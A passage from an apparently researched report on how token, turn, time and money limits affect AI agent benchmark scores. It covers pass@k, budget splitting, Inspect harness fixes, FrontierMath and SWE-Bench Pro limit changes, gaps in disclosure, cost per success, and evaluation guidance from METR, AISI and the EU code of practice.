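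The smaller gains are less certain. With at most ten recorded runs per task, pass@10 depends only on whether any run succeeded. The gain on FrontierMath is two extra successes among 72 model-task combinations. The comparison also mixes runs with and without oracle feedback. McFadyen and colleagues justify this by noting that the first submission comes before any feedback, but they count the first correct submission, which may come after feedback.

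On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. They scored lower because they were making use of the later part of a long run, which splitting the budget cut off. A model that already solves most tasks has less to gain from extra attempts, which could explain a smaller gain but not a lower score. Evaluators who rely on many short runs may therefore underestimate the newest models most, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on six models and 12 FrontierMath tasks.

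In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents had a total of 100 million tokens to work on a shape-packing puzzle. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. Elo is the chess rating system, in which leads of this size mean winning about 82% and 89% of the time. This was a single puzzle, but it makes sense that the best number would lie between one and ten, because each session needs enough tokens to make progress and eventually stops improving.

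*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found a similar slowdown. On one machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Matching the benefit of running more 6-hour agents and keeping the best result would have required a gain of about 3.4 points.

Starting again also throws away useful work. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) took partly finished reasoning by a small model, Ministral-3, and compared continuing it with starting afresh on the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine cases that allowed a direct comparison, usually by a wide margin. But in 11 of 13 cases, a fresh start reached the target success rate if it had enough tokens, so the earlier work mostly saved tokens rather than making new problems solvable. In all these cases, the model's chances had improved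 only late in its reasoning, and the tasks involved single answers, not agents using tools.

### Finding the run that succeeded

pass@k credits the agent with a success if one of its runs was right, but a user with ten different repairs has to decide which to install. Someone who picks at random gets the success rate of a single run. If the evaluator has split a fixed budget, this is the rate for a single shallow run, which can't be higher than the rate for the deep run on a success curve. Without a way to recognise the right answer, splitting the budget therefore makes the user worse off, or at best no better off.

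*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) shows how much of the gain a good but imperfect selector can recover. The figures are for Qwen3-30B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems.

| How the final program is chosen | From 8 programs | From 64 programs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| By a published model-based checker | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| By an answer key | 81.1% | 86.3% |

With 8 programs, the checker recovered about half of the possible gain. With 64, the answer key found correct programs for another 5.2% of problems, but the checker improved by only 0.1 points. The extra programs included more correct ones, but probably also more wrong ones that looked right. This comparison is approximate because the checker's results come from an earlier study with its own set of programs. The paper's newer checker did better but still fell short of the answer key.

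Taking the most common answer uses fewer resources, but it works only when runs give answers that can match, such as numbers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that it can't help with only two answers, because they either agree or tie. Voting also fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right, although pass@k would count that task as solved.

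A better way to choose among runs is to check each result. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model that ran such checks picked a successful run in 30 of 36 groups, compared with 24 when the same model only read the records and scored them. Most of those scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences decided the choice. The checks failed in two groups because the environment couldn't run the software they required. The tokens and time that checks use should be counted in the total for producing the answer.

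pass@k is the right measure when success is obvious and failures cost little, as when an attacker can try a break-in repeatedly without anyone noticing. It's a poor measure for a help desk agent, which can't refund the same customer ten times and keep the best result. A company is more likely to care whether the agent handles ten different customers correctly. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that all ten go well is about 11%.

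## Limits that change between runs, and what published results disclose

If an evaluator repeats a test after six months with the same limit of 2 million tokens, the agent may be able to do more or less work than before. The harness may have changed, the model service may have new defaults, and the same text may count as a different number of tokens. Readers often can't tell, because most published results leave out several of their limits.

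### How a limit changes while its number stays the same

In each row of this table, the evaluator's stated limit stays the same.

| Change | What it does | Likely effect on the score | Log entry that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness update | Counts usage differently, or stops something different at the limit | Up or down | Harness version and the reason each run ended |
| Higher default reasoning effort | Uses more tokens per turn, which leaves fewer turns | Usually up, but down if the limit is tight | Effort setting and reasoning tokens of each model call |
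| Later compaction trigger | Keeps more history but re-sends more of it each turn | Up if the agent was forgetting things, down if tokens are short | Prompt size at each compaction |
| Tokenizer that splits text into more pieces | Fits less text under a token limit | Down | Token count of an unchanged first prompt |
| Price rise | Allows fewer turns under a money limit | Down | Prices the harness used |
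| More runs in parallel on the same machines | Makes each run wait longer | Down under a time limit | Number of parallel runs, with clock time and working time |

A tokenizer that produces more tokens, or a higher price, reduces the number of turns less than proportionally, because the late turns it removes use the most tokens. In the earlier example of a growing prompt, an agent reaches 2 million total tokens on turn 51. If a new tokenizer produced 20% more tokens from the same text, the agent would reach the limit on turn 46. If Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices doubled, an agent without prompt caching would reach a $2 limit on turn 24 instead of turn 35.

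A mistake in the effort setting can be hard to spot from the score. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes a bug that made Epoch run GPT-5 at medium effort instead of high, as intended. GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort and 27% when the run was corrected to high. A 2-point difference on 290 problems could easily be chance, so only a record of the effort setting would reliably have revealed the mistake.

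The model behind a name can also change. According to UK AISI's changelog for Inspect, requests for the retired model deepseek-v4-flash now go to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so an evaluator who repeats an old command would test a newer model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* warns that a provider's default settings and the route a request takes to a model can also change between runs.

Applying one limit to three harnesses was also difficult in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). Goose and OpenHands-SDK were limited to 40 turns. OpenCode had no turn setting the evaluators could use, so only a 15-minute time limit applied. What counted as a turn also differed between harnesses, and one turn could include several model calls.

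### Fixes to Inspect's limits

UK AISI released 24 versions of Inspect between 16 September and 31 October 2026, so readers cannot tell how an evaluation's limits worked unless the report gives the version number.

Two fixes in the 31 October version concern outside agent programs, such as Claude Code, that Inspect connects to a task through a "bridge". Previously, Inspect ended the whole run if a bridged agent, or a tool that Inspect provided to it, reached its own limit. Now only the agent or the tool call stops. For example, if an evaluator allowed 2 million tokens for a run and 200,000 for a bridged agent, an agent that used up its 200,000 could, in the old version, end a run that had most of its tokens left. Scores in such evaluations should rise after the update, even though the stated limits are the same.

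Other fixes in October tightened limits. Inspect had undercounted working time by subtracting overlapping waits more than once and by leaving out work done while another part of the run was waiting. It had also undercounted usage when one model call led to several billed requests. All three faults let some agents work past their stated limits, so their scores would tend to fall after the fixes.

On 9 October, UK AISI fixed a fault in Inspect that affected only OpenAI's reasoning models. Inspect had counted their re-sent reasoning twice, which triggered compaction too early. In a comparison at the same compaction threshold, Inspect would have summarized the OpenAI models' histories sooner than those of Claude models. This could have lowered the OpenAI models' scores by losing detail or raised them by reducing the tokens used in later turns. Three weeks before the fix, UK AISI had changed the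 summaries to preserve more detail, including pieces of code.

For money limits, Inspect now uses the prices of the model that served each request. This matters when a service passes a refused request to a model with different prices.

UK AISI doesn't say how much any of these faults changed scores, and most of them arise only in particular set-ups. An affected evaluator may not have to repeat every run. If a fix tightens a limit, the evaluator can cut the old runs off at the corrected limit, as when drawing a success curve, provided the logs contain the usage of each model call. The evaluator needs new runs if the fix loosens a limit, because the old ones stopped too early.

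Wang and colleagues point out that the code used to connect outside harnesses can also alter settings such as the generation parameters, and that it needs regular maintenance as those harnesses evolve.

### FrontierMath, from 10,000 tokens to 1 million

FrontierMath's token limit has grown about a hundredfold since 2024, though the original limit is uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues list 10,000 tokens for the original 2024 paper in one table, but write elsewhere that the paper gave no fixed budget. Epoch AI's later harness allowed 100,000 tokens.

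In October 2025, Epoch AI reported a trial with ten times the previous limit, in which GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29%. The model had exceeded the previous limit on 3% of problems and never exceeded the new one. Those problems can account for at most 3 of the 4 percentage points gained, and the rest may be due to chance.

The harness may also have cut short more than 3% of problems. Under the current instructions, the agent has 1 million tokens but must submit an answer in its next message once it has used 660,000. If the earlier harness forced an answer at the same fraction of its limit, it did so at 66,000 tokens, and some agents would have answered before reaching 100,000. Readers could not learn this from a report that gave only the hard limit.

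Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which covers the benchmark's hardest problems, includes a dated list of changes. Models were increasingly exceeding the token limit, so Epoch AI raised it for all of them on 13 November 2025. It gave the benchmark a new version number and re-ran a selection of recent, high-scoring models. The other models' scores still came from the smaller budget, so anyone plotting progress over time needs to check the version of each result. Epoch AI also changed the version number each time it upgraded Inspect, so readers can tell when the harness changed even if the token limit didn't.

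Epoch AI also handled service errors differently between models. When it tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, it didn't retry the 8 of 48 problems on which a request failed because of a network error or timeout. It scored them as they stood, usually as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem, but could have scored as high as 19% if it had solved all eight. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI retried failed problems at least ten times and marked three as wrong when the errors continued. It had also marked 21 of 290 problems wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easier tiers, but a later re-run had no such errors, so Epoch AI removed the model from its list of affected results.

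Some Tier 4 results didn't use the standard harness. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, up from the previous best of 19%. Requests to the model had been timing out in the harness, so Epoch AI entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, where Epoch AI's token limit didn't apply. The 12-point improvement therefore involves both a new model and different test conditions.

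Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a test with no limit on model calls or tokens. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers didn't see the problems. This protected against cheating, but the budget still wasn't comparable with that of the standard harness, a difference the paper discloses.

Keeping the same limit doesn't make scores comparable if the problems have changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still allows 1 million tokens, but the June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

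### SWE-Bench Pro, from 50 turns to 250

Scale AI first ran its benchmark SWE-Bench Pro with limits of $2 and 50 turns per task. In the notes to the *SWE-Bench Pro* code repository, it acknowledges that these limits held models back and announces further runs with 250 turns and no spending limit. For those runs, it lists scores of 43.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.3% for GPT-5 at high effort.

McFadyen and colleagues estimate that raising the turn limit fivefold, from 50 to 250, allows roughly 34 times as many tokens. A model's score at 50 turns is little help in predicting its score at 250.

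Prices and prompt caching also affect which of the original limits would have stopped a run first. In the example run at Sonnet 5.5's prices, the agent would reach the $2 limit first without caching and the 50-turn limit first with it, so "$2 and 50 turns" is incomplete without the prices and the caching rule.

McFadyen and colleagues list a range of 50 to 250 turns for Scale AI's public leaderboard, so its results may have been produced under different limits. Results that companies publish themselves are usually harder to interpret. Of the 20 SWE-Bench Pro sources that McFadyen and colleagues audited, 17 didn't report any limit on tokens, turns, time or money, so readers can't tell whether those runs were capped at 50 turns, 250 turns or not at all.

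### What published results leave out

The audit covers seven benchmarks and 61 sources, including papers, model announcements, system cards (developers' reports on a model's tests and risks) and leaderboards. The sources describe 89 set-ups in total. A source that reports two benchmarks counts once for each.

| Setting | Sources that don't document it |
|---|---|
| Token limit | 42 of 61 (69%) |
| Turn limit | 57 of 61 (93%) |
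| Time limit | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| Cost limit | 57 of 61 (93%) |
| Submissions per run | 28 of 61 (46%) |
| Runs per task | 34 of 61 (56%) |

When a limit is undocumented, readers can't tell whether the evaluator set none or set one that stopped many of the runs. Evaluators can easily avoid this problem by stating when there was no limit. The Terminal-Bench paper states that its harness had no cap on tokens and no hard cap on turns, and both count as documented in the audit.

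The audit overstates how many sources give a time limit for the run. Of the 14 it counts, eight give only FrontierMath's limit of 30 seconds per tool call, which doesn't limit the length of a run because an agent could make hundreds of calls. So 55 of the 61 sources (90%) give no time limit for the run.

The figure for token limits depends on which benchmarks the audit includes, and a different mix could easily move it by 10 or 20 points. Nine of the 12 FrontierMath sources document a token limit, mostly because Epoch AI publishes its settings, but only one of the 20 SWE-Bench Pro sources does. Some of the missing information may be available elsewhere, such as in the code of a public harness.

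AISI's own disclosure record is mixed. The audit, most of whose authors work at AISI, finds none of the six settings in AISI's 2024 reports on hacking tests of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A published token limit can also mislead readers if it doesn't specify whether cached tokens count. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a limit of 2 million uncached tokens. If all the re-sent text in the example run came from the cache, the agent would reach that limit after about 1,000 turns, whereas it would reach a limit of 2 million total tokens on turn 51.

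The audit doesn't cover harness versions, compaction rules or the number of parallel runs, so a source could document all six settings and still leave out most of the changes described above.

### A minimal disclosure record

Two recent papers are good examples of how to disclose limits. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) has a table that lists each limit with its value and explains how the harness enforces it. The table includes a limit of 200 tool calls but notes that it never stops a run, because the run always reaches the limit of 200 messages first. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that none of its runs in the OpenHands harness ended at the $75 cost limit, so readers can ignore that limit. It also states that its two cooperating agents shared one budget of tokens and time but had 200 steps each.

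*Harness-Bench* (2026) gives its context threshold, turn limit, number of runs and exact harness versions, such as Claude Code 2.1.220. For results from the DeepSWE benchmark, Epoch AI explains that timeouts count as failures and provider errors are excluded, and its data include the average cost, output tokens and steps.

The following record is for an invented evaluation. It fits on one page and covers the settings most likely to change a score.

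| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name; high reasoning effort, set explicitly |
| Harness | Inspect 0.3.287 with its standard agent; settings file published |
| Token limit | 5 million total tokens per run, including cached input and sub-agents but not judge models |
| Limit per response | 32,000 output tokens, including reasoning; a cut-off response ends the run |
| Turn limit | 400 per run |
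| Time limits | 4 hours of clock time per run; 3 minutes per command |
| Money limit | None |
| At a limit | Harness scores the work as it stands; agent doesn't know its limits and gets no warning |
| Compaction | Same model summarizes the history when it passes 130,000 tokens |
| Submissions | One per run, without feedback |
| Retries | Up to 10 per failed model call; crashed runs resume from the last checkpoint up to 3 times |
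| Machines | 20 runs in parallel; 4 processors and 16 GB of memory each |
| Tasks and runs | 100 tasks, 5 runs each; 496 of 500 runs scored |
| How runs ended | Agent finished: 410 (82.0%); token limit: 65 (13.0%); clock time: 15 (3.0%); response limit: 6 (1.2%); turn limit: 0; unresolved crash: 4 (0.8%) |
| Result | 258 of 496 runs succeeded (52.0%); none of the 86 runs that ended at a limit succeeded |

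A reader can use the last two rows to calculate the most the limits could have lowered the score. If all 86 stopped runs had succeeded with higher limits, the score would have been 69%, which is 17 points higher. The token limit accounts for up to 13 of those points and the turn limit for none. An evaluator who wants to measure the limits' actual effect would therefore start by raising the token limit.

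## Choosing a limit when money is short

Raising a limit to see what it was hiding costs money, and most evaluators have a fixed sum to spend. The total cost of an evaluation is

number of tasks × runs per task × mean cost per run

A higher limit raises the mean cost per run, so a fixed budget covers fewer tasks or repeats. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with 50 million tokens, and at that price $10,000 buys about 1,000 runs. AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60, so an evaluator who budgeted that much for every run would set aside up to six times the money needed.

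The average cost of someone else's tasks can mislead, though. On average, Irregular paid under $1 per run for its easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few. If 90 tasks cost $1 per run and ten cost $100, the ten make up 92% of the bill. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each, but the cost of running one agent on one benchmark varied by four orders of magnitude.

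### Fewer repeats or a lower limit?

Repeats are often the best thing to cut. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well an agent does on a type of task and tests it on n examples, with k runs each. The standard error of the average score (the typical size of its random error) is

√(B/n + W/(nk))

where B is the variance of the agent's success probability from task to task, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. The table uses B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, which are plausible values for an agent that succeeds about half the time. Every design costs $10,000.

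| Mean cost per run | Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100 | 2 | 4.5 points |
| $10 | 100 | 10 | 4.0 points |
| $2.50 | 100 | 40 | 3.9 points |
| $10 | 500 | 2 | 2.0 points |
| $2.50 | 2,000 | 2 | 1.0 point |

With 100 tasks, cutting from ten runs per task to two frees enough money to spend five times as much on each run, and the error rises only from 4.0 to 4.5 points. Increasing to 40 cheaper runs per task hardly helps, because most of the error comes from which tasks are in the set. Adding tasks would reduce that error, but someone has to write them. Repeats matter more when comparing two models on the same tasks, because differences between tasks largely cancel out.

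The last column leaves out the error from setting the limit too low, and adding tasks or repeats doesn't reduce that error. If 8% of tasks need more than 10 million tokens, as in AISI's hacking suite, an evaluator with a 10-million-token limit will miss them whether the set has 100 tasks or 2,000.

### The dip in cost per success

Irregular proposed using cost per success to set the limit. With a very low limit, almost no run succeeds and each success is expensive. As the limit rises, the cost per success falls at first. It rises again once most of the extra money goes to agents that have already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

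An invented example with 100 runs at each of three limits:

| Limit | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $200 | 5 | $40 | – |
| Middle | $600 | 20 | $30 | $27 |
| High | $1,800 | 30 | $60 | $120 |

Each success costs least at the middle limit, but the agent succeeds 50% more often at the high one. If a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in 25% of runs, this model would reach that threshold at the high limit but not at the middle one.

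AISI suggests that finding the dip "can maximise capability estimation without overspending". It can't do both. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success for as long as each extra success costs less than the average so far. At the bottom of the dip, the next success costs exactly the average, so the success rate must still be rising there. (With only a few successes, the dip can coincide with the last one, but then the data are too thin to locate either the dip or the ceiling.)

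AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose its success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget throughout, failed runs always use their whole budget, and cost is proportional to tokens. Cost per success is then lowest at a limit of about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds 8% of the time and each success takes about 36 million tokens. At a limit of 50 million, each success takes about 129 million. An evaluator who chose the limit with the lowest cost per success would therefore report 8% for a model that can reach 30%.

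A company that wants cheap successes should set its limit at the dip, where each success costs least. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs to apply the plateau test to the success curve, and to pay for runs well past the dip.

### Pilots

A pilot is a small trial with a high limit, which the evaluator uses to choose a lower limit for the main evaluation. For example, the evaluator might run 30 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, find that the last success came at 12 million, and set the main limit at 20 million.

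A small pilot can miss the tasks that need the most tokens. If 8% of tasks need more than 10 million tokens, a random pilot of ten tasks has a 43% chance of including none of them, and a pilot of 30 has an 8% chance. Choosing mostly long tasks for the pilot helps, since those are the most likely to need a high limit. The pilot also has to use the newest model in the evaluation, because a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. AISI is working on a similar idea, a "minimum informative budget" above which a model's reach stops growing.

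### Continuing only the runs that hit the limit

Another option is to start every run with a low limit and continue only the runs that reach it, under a higher limit. If the agent doesn't know its limit and resumes from where it stopped, the results are the same as if every run had had the higher limit from the start. The cost is also the same, because the runs that finished early would not have used the extra tokens.

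An evaluator can save money by continuing only a random sample of the runs that hit the limit. Suppose 1,000 runs have a limit of 5 million tokens, and 450 succeed, 150 give up and 400 hit the limit. At about $1 per million tokens, continuing all 400 to 50 million tokens would cost up to $18,000, while continuing 80 of them would cost up to $3,600. If 8 of the 80 succeed, the evaluator can estimate that 40 of the 400 would have, which raises the estimated score from 45% to 49%. Sampling saves up to $14,400 and adds a standard error of only about 1.3 percentage points.

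The sample has to be random, because runs picked for looking promising will succeed more often than the other 320 would. Restarting the runs from scratch would also inflate the score, as re-running failures does.

### Stopping early

Evaluators can also stop runs that look hopeless. METR's 2024 protocol allows this on the harder tasks if the model is "obviously unlikely to succeed". This is sensible when a model can't do the one-hour tasks and is about to start the 100-hour ones. Stopping partway through a run is riskier, because a model making slow progress can look like it is stuck in a loop.

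An evaluator can check a stopping rule by letting a random share of the runs it would stop continue. If a rule would stop 300 runs and save $20 on each, letting 30 of them continue costs $600 and still saves $5,400. A check this small can expose a bad rule, but it can't prove that a rule is harmless. Even if none of the 30 succeeds, the true success rate among such runs could still be as high as 10% (a standard rule of thumb puts the upper bound at 3 divided by the number of runs), which would mean 27 missed successes among the other 270.

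Evaluators can also stop repeat runs early. Under METR's protocol, the evaluator runs every task once and, if the 95% confidence interval for the score still includes the danger threshold, repeats the whole set until the interval lies below it. If it never does, the evaluator treats the model as above the threshold. METR requires a correction for checking the interval repeatedly, because each check is another chance to clear the model by luck. With five equally spaced checks and no correction, the chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 7%.

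### Extrapolating from short runs

The cheapest option is to run agents with a low limit and predict how they would do with a higher one. AISI asked for methods of doing this in March 2026 and reported in July that it was developing them. They would save a lot of money, but existing results show that a simple method's predictions can be badly wrong.

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 19.0% of Lai and colleagues' computer tasks with 30 steps and 29.2% with 40. Extending a straight line through those points, with steps on a logarithmic scale, gives about 44% at 60 steps, but the model solved 30.7%. The same method applied to the 20- and 30-step results gives 23% at 40 steps, which is 6 points too low.

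*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, posted by joelbkr, describes a case where METR researchers underestimated the effect of more attempts. When they first tested agents on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, they expected performance to level off soon as they added attempts, but it kept rising. An evaluator who extrapolates from shorter runs should therefore pay for at least a few long ones to check the prediction, and shouldn't use an unchecked prediction to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

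### Trying a cheap model first

A company that doesn't mind which model fixes its software can also save money by trying a small model first. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, a small model attempts each task under a time limit. If it runs out of time or its repair fails the tests, a large model starts the task from scratch.

The researchers recorded GLM-4.7-Flash (the small model) and GLM-4.7 (the large one) working separately on SWE-bench Verified, then calculated how the combined system would have done on 466 tasks, without actually running it. They measured cost in GPU-hours, the running time multiplied by the number of graphics processors the model occupies.

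| | Large model only | Small model first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GPU-hours, all tasks | 2,585 | 2,160 (16.4% less) |
| GPU-hours, easy tasks | 821 | 546 (33.5% less) |
| Average time per task | 41.6 minutes | 84.5 minutes |

These figures are for a 120-minute timeout, the longest in the study and the one that saved the most. Every run already had a two-hour limit, so this timeout stopped nothing early. Very short timeouts stopped the small model before it could finish tasks it would have solved, so the system paid for both models. The saving depended on the benchmark's tests, which identified the small model's failed repairs. A developer without those tests would accept some wrong repairs or pay to check them, so 16.4% is probably close to the most this pair of models could save.

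Some of the cascade's 2.2-point lead in solve rate may be luck, because it gets two attempts at many tasks while the large model alone gets one.

This method can't measure the large model's ability, because the score reflects the combined performance of both models. It does illustrate a risk of low limits, since a run that the harness stops just before it succeeds costs nearly as much as a successful run and produces nothing.

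### When the whole evaluation runs out of money

Many evaluators also set an overall spending limit to guard against a mistake in the prices or a batch of runaway agents. If the evaluation reaches that limit partway through, the finished tasks are not a fair sample of the whole set.

The agent from the earlier example of crashed runs solves 80% of 100 short tasks and 20% of 100 long ones. If each short task costs $1 and each long one $19, the full evaluation costs $2,000 and gives a score of 50%. Suppose the evaluator instead sets an overall limit of $1,000 and starts all 200 runs at once, with every run spending money at the same rate. The short tasks finish when total spending reaches $200. The other $800 brings each long run to $9, less than half of its full cost, before the limit stops it. Only the short tasks have finished, so the score over finished tasks is 80%.

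Some runs would finish before the money ran out, but these would tend to be the quick successes, because stuck agents spend more. The problem is worse when comparing two models, because the cheaper one would get further through the task list before the money ran out.

To prevent this, the evaluator can run every task once, then every task a second time, and so on. If the money runs out during the fourth round, the evaluator can discard that round and keep the three complete ones. A limit per run also helps, because the evaluation then can't cost more than that limit multiplied by the number of runs, apart from small overshoots.

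In the cascade study, the finished set was skewed toward easier tasks, though no spending limit caused this. The researchers left out 34 of the 500 tasks because one or both models lacked a usable record. This removed 2% of the easy tasks, 9% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. The large model scored 71.2% on the remaining 466 tasks, but its published success rates at each difficulty imply a score of about 69% on all 500.

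### $300 for each of 68 unsolved problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), an evaluation run for Epoch AI, clearly shows the cost of a higher limit. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 from the hundreds of unsolved problems that Paul Erdős posed or made popular. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time, and a tool that reports how much of each is left.

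A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom divide the $300 limit by the 3% success rate to get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per resolution.

A pricing mistake makes the run more informative. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only resolutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a third one at $405. Readers can use their figures to work out the cost per success at different limits.

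| Limit per attempt | Resolved | Approximate total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 2 | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| $300 | 2 | $20,300 | $10,100 |
| About $560 | 3 | $37,000 | $12,400 |

(The run's reported cost of "roughly $20,000" therefore seems to be what it would have cost with the intended limit. The actual bill was probably nearer $37,000.)

The dip is at or below $250, but its position depends on only two resolved conjectures and is too uncertain to rely on. In repeated attempts, resolving one of them cost from $47 to $271. The correction is also imperfect, because the agent paced itself using a tool that showed $140 left when it had in fact already spent its $300.

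Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. Its four successful attempts on the three additional conjectures cost $363, $405, $617 and $1,384, so testing with the $300 limit had missed all three. Most of the extra money went to failed attempts. Astra made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the 63 conjectures it did not resolve.

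The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Counting only the cheapest success on each conjecture, one could truthfully announce five solutions "for under $1,600". OpenAI made a similar claim in August 2026, when it put the cost of ten mathematical results from Astra at about $2,000, according to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, objected that the cost of any failed attempts should count too. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, and at Astra's own prices the figure would be nearer $4,000. The cost of the successful attempts is a guide to what a solution costs once the agent is on the right track, but budgeting for the next solution requires the cost per success, which includes spending on failed attempts.

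The score of 2 in 68 may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because an agent can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) limits its conclusion to this harness and this budget. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI, so they show that AI could solve those problems, but not what Astra would have done with more than $300.

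Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs per problem for another set of unsolved problems, each run with up to 1 million output tokens. Comparing the four runs shows how much the results depend on luck, which a single $300 attempt can't show.

### Do very expensive successes matter?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in December 2025 that people who extrapolate time horizons overlook what the work costs. Using a METR chart of performance against spending, he found each model's lowest cost for an hour's worth of human work, which ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. A human engineer costs about $120 an hour. But on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, the longest that o3 could complete half the time, its rate was $350 an hour. Each attempt therefore cost about $525 and, because half of them failed, each success cost about $1,050, compared with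 $180 for a person.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. If that continues, the newest models will first reach each horizon at a price few people would pay, and the headline trend will overstate what models can do at a practical price. His evidence is a handful of models on one chart, which he suspected overstated the prices of OpenAI's models several times over. AISI's results also suggest that costs can be practical, at least for hacking, since its runs of up to 50 million tokens cost less than an hour of an engineer's time.

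On the other side, AISI argues that a capability that is too expensive now may become affordable, because token prices keep falling. Some people can also pay today's price. Suppose an agent succeeds at a break-in once in 1,000 runs, at $10 a run. Each success costs $10,000 on average. No help desk would use the agent at that price, but a criminal group with $1 million could afford 100 successes and might need only one. An open mathematical problem also has to be solved only once.

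The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ord accepts that prices will fall after a model first reaches a horizon, but argues that forecasters should allow for the delay. If prices halved every year, a success that cost eight times too much would become affordable in three years. A company deciding what to buy can ignore that success until then, but a government worried about misuse needs those years to prepare, and it will lose them if evaluators stop every run at the price a company would pay. Evaluators working for such a government should count very expensive successes and report what each one cost.

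### What official and expert guidance asks for

In 2024, METR proposed giving each task a budget of at least twice what it would cost to have a person do it. At $100 an hour, a 15-minute task would get $50 and a 12-hour task $2,400. The $2,400 is over 40 times what AISI spent on its most expensive run. METR acknowledged that success at 20 times the human cost might still be concerning. It chose twice partly because agents at the time rarely made good use of much more, which is less true of newer models. For tasks where a single success would be dangerous, METR suggested ten times the usual budget, which the agent could divide between one long attempt and several short ones. METR intended the whole evaluation to cost less than $2 million and take less than a month.

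The METR researchers behind RE-Bench have since proposed a similar rule: let an agent spend until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would. Few benchmarks allow nearly that much spending. For example, joelbkr and a colleague compare a few dollars per run on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with human work worth hundreds of dollars.

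METR's elicitation guidelines, also from 2024, treat budget-related failures differently depending on the cause. If the evaluator set the wrong token or time limit, that is a bug to fix before repeating the run. If an agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left, the evaluator should fix that too, for instance by telling the agent how much remains. An agent that runs out because it checks every step too carefully is a harder case, since hurrying it might hurt its performance on other tasks. Evaluators may fix this during the test, or try to fix it on practice tasks and then accept any remaining failures. METR described this advice as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested.

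The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could do, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The listed examples include adapting the amount of computation a model may use during a test. The evaluator therefore has to estimate what a misuser would spend.

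*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's safety chapter, defines a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The definition is about security, not evaluation budgets, but it could help by giving a sense of scale. The chapter also lists ways to show that a result is sound, including using large enough samples and repeating tests under different conditions. Running the same agent at several limits would be a natural way to vary the conditions.

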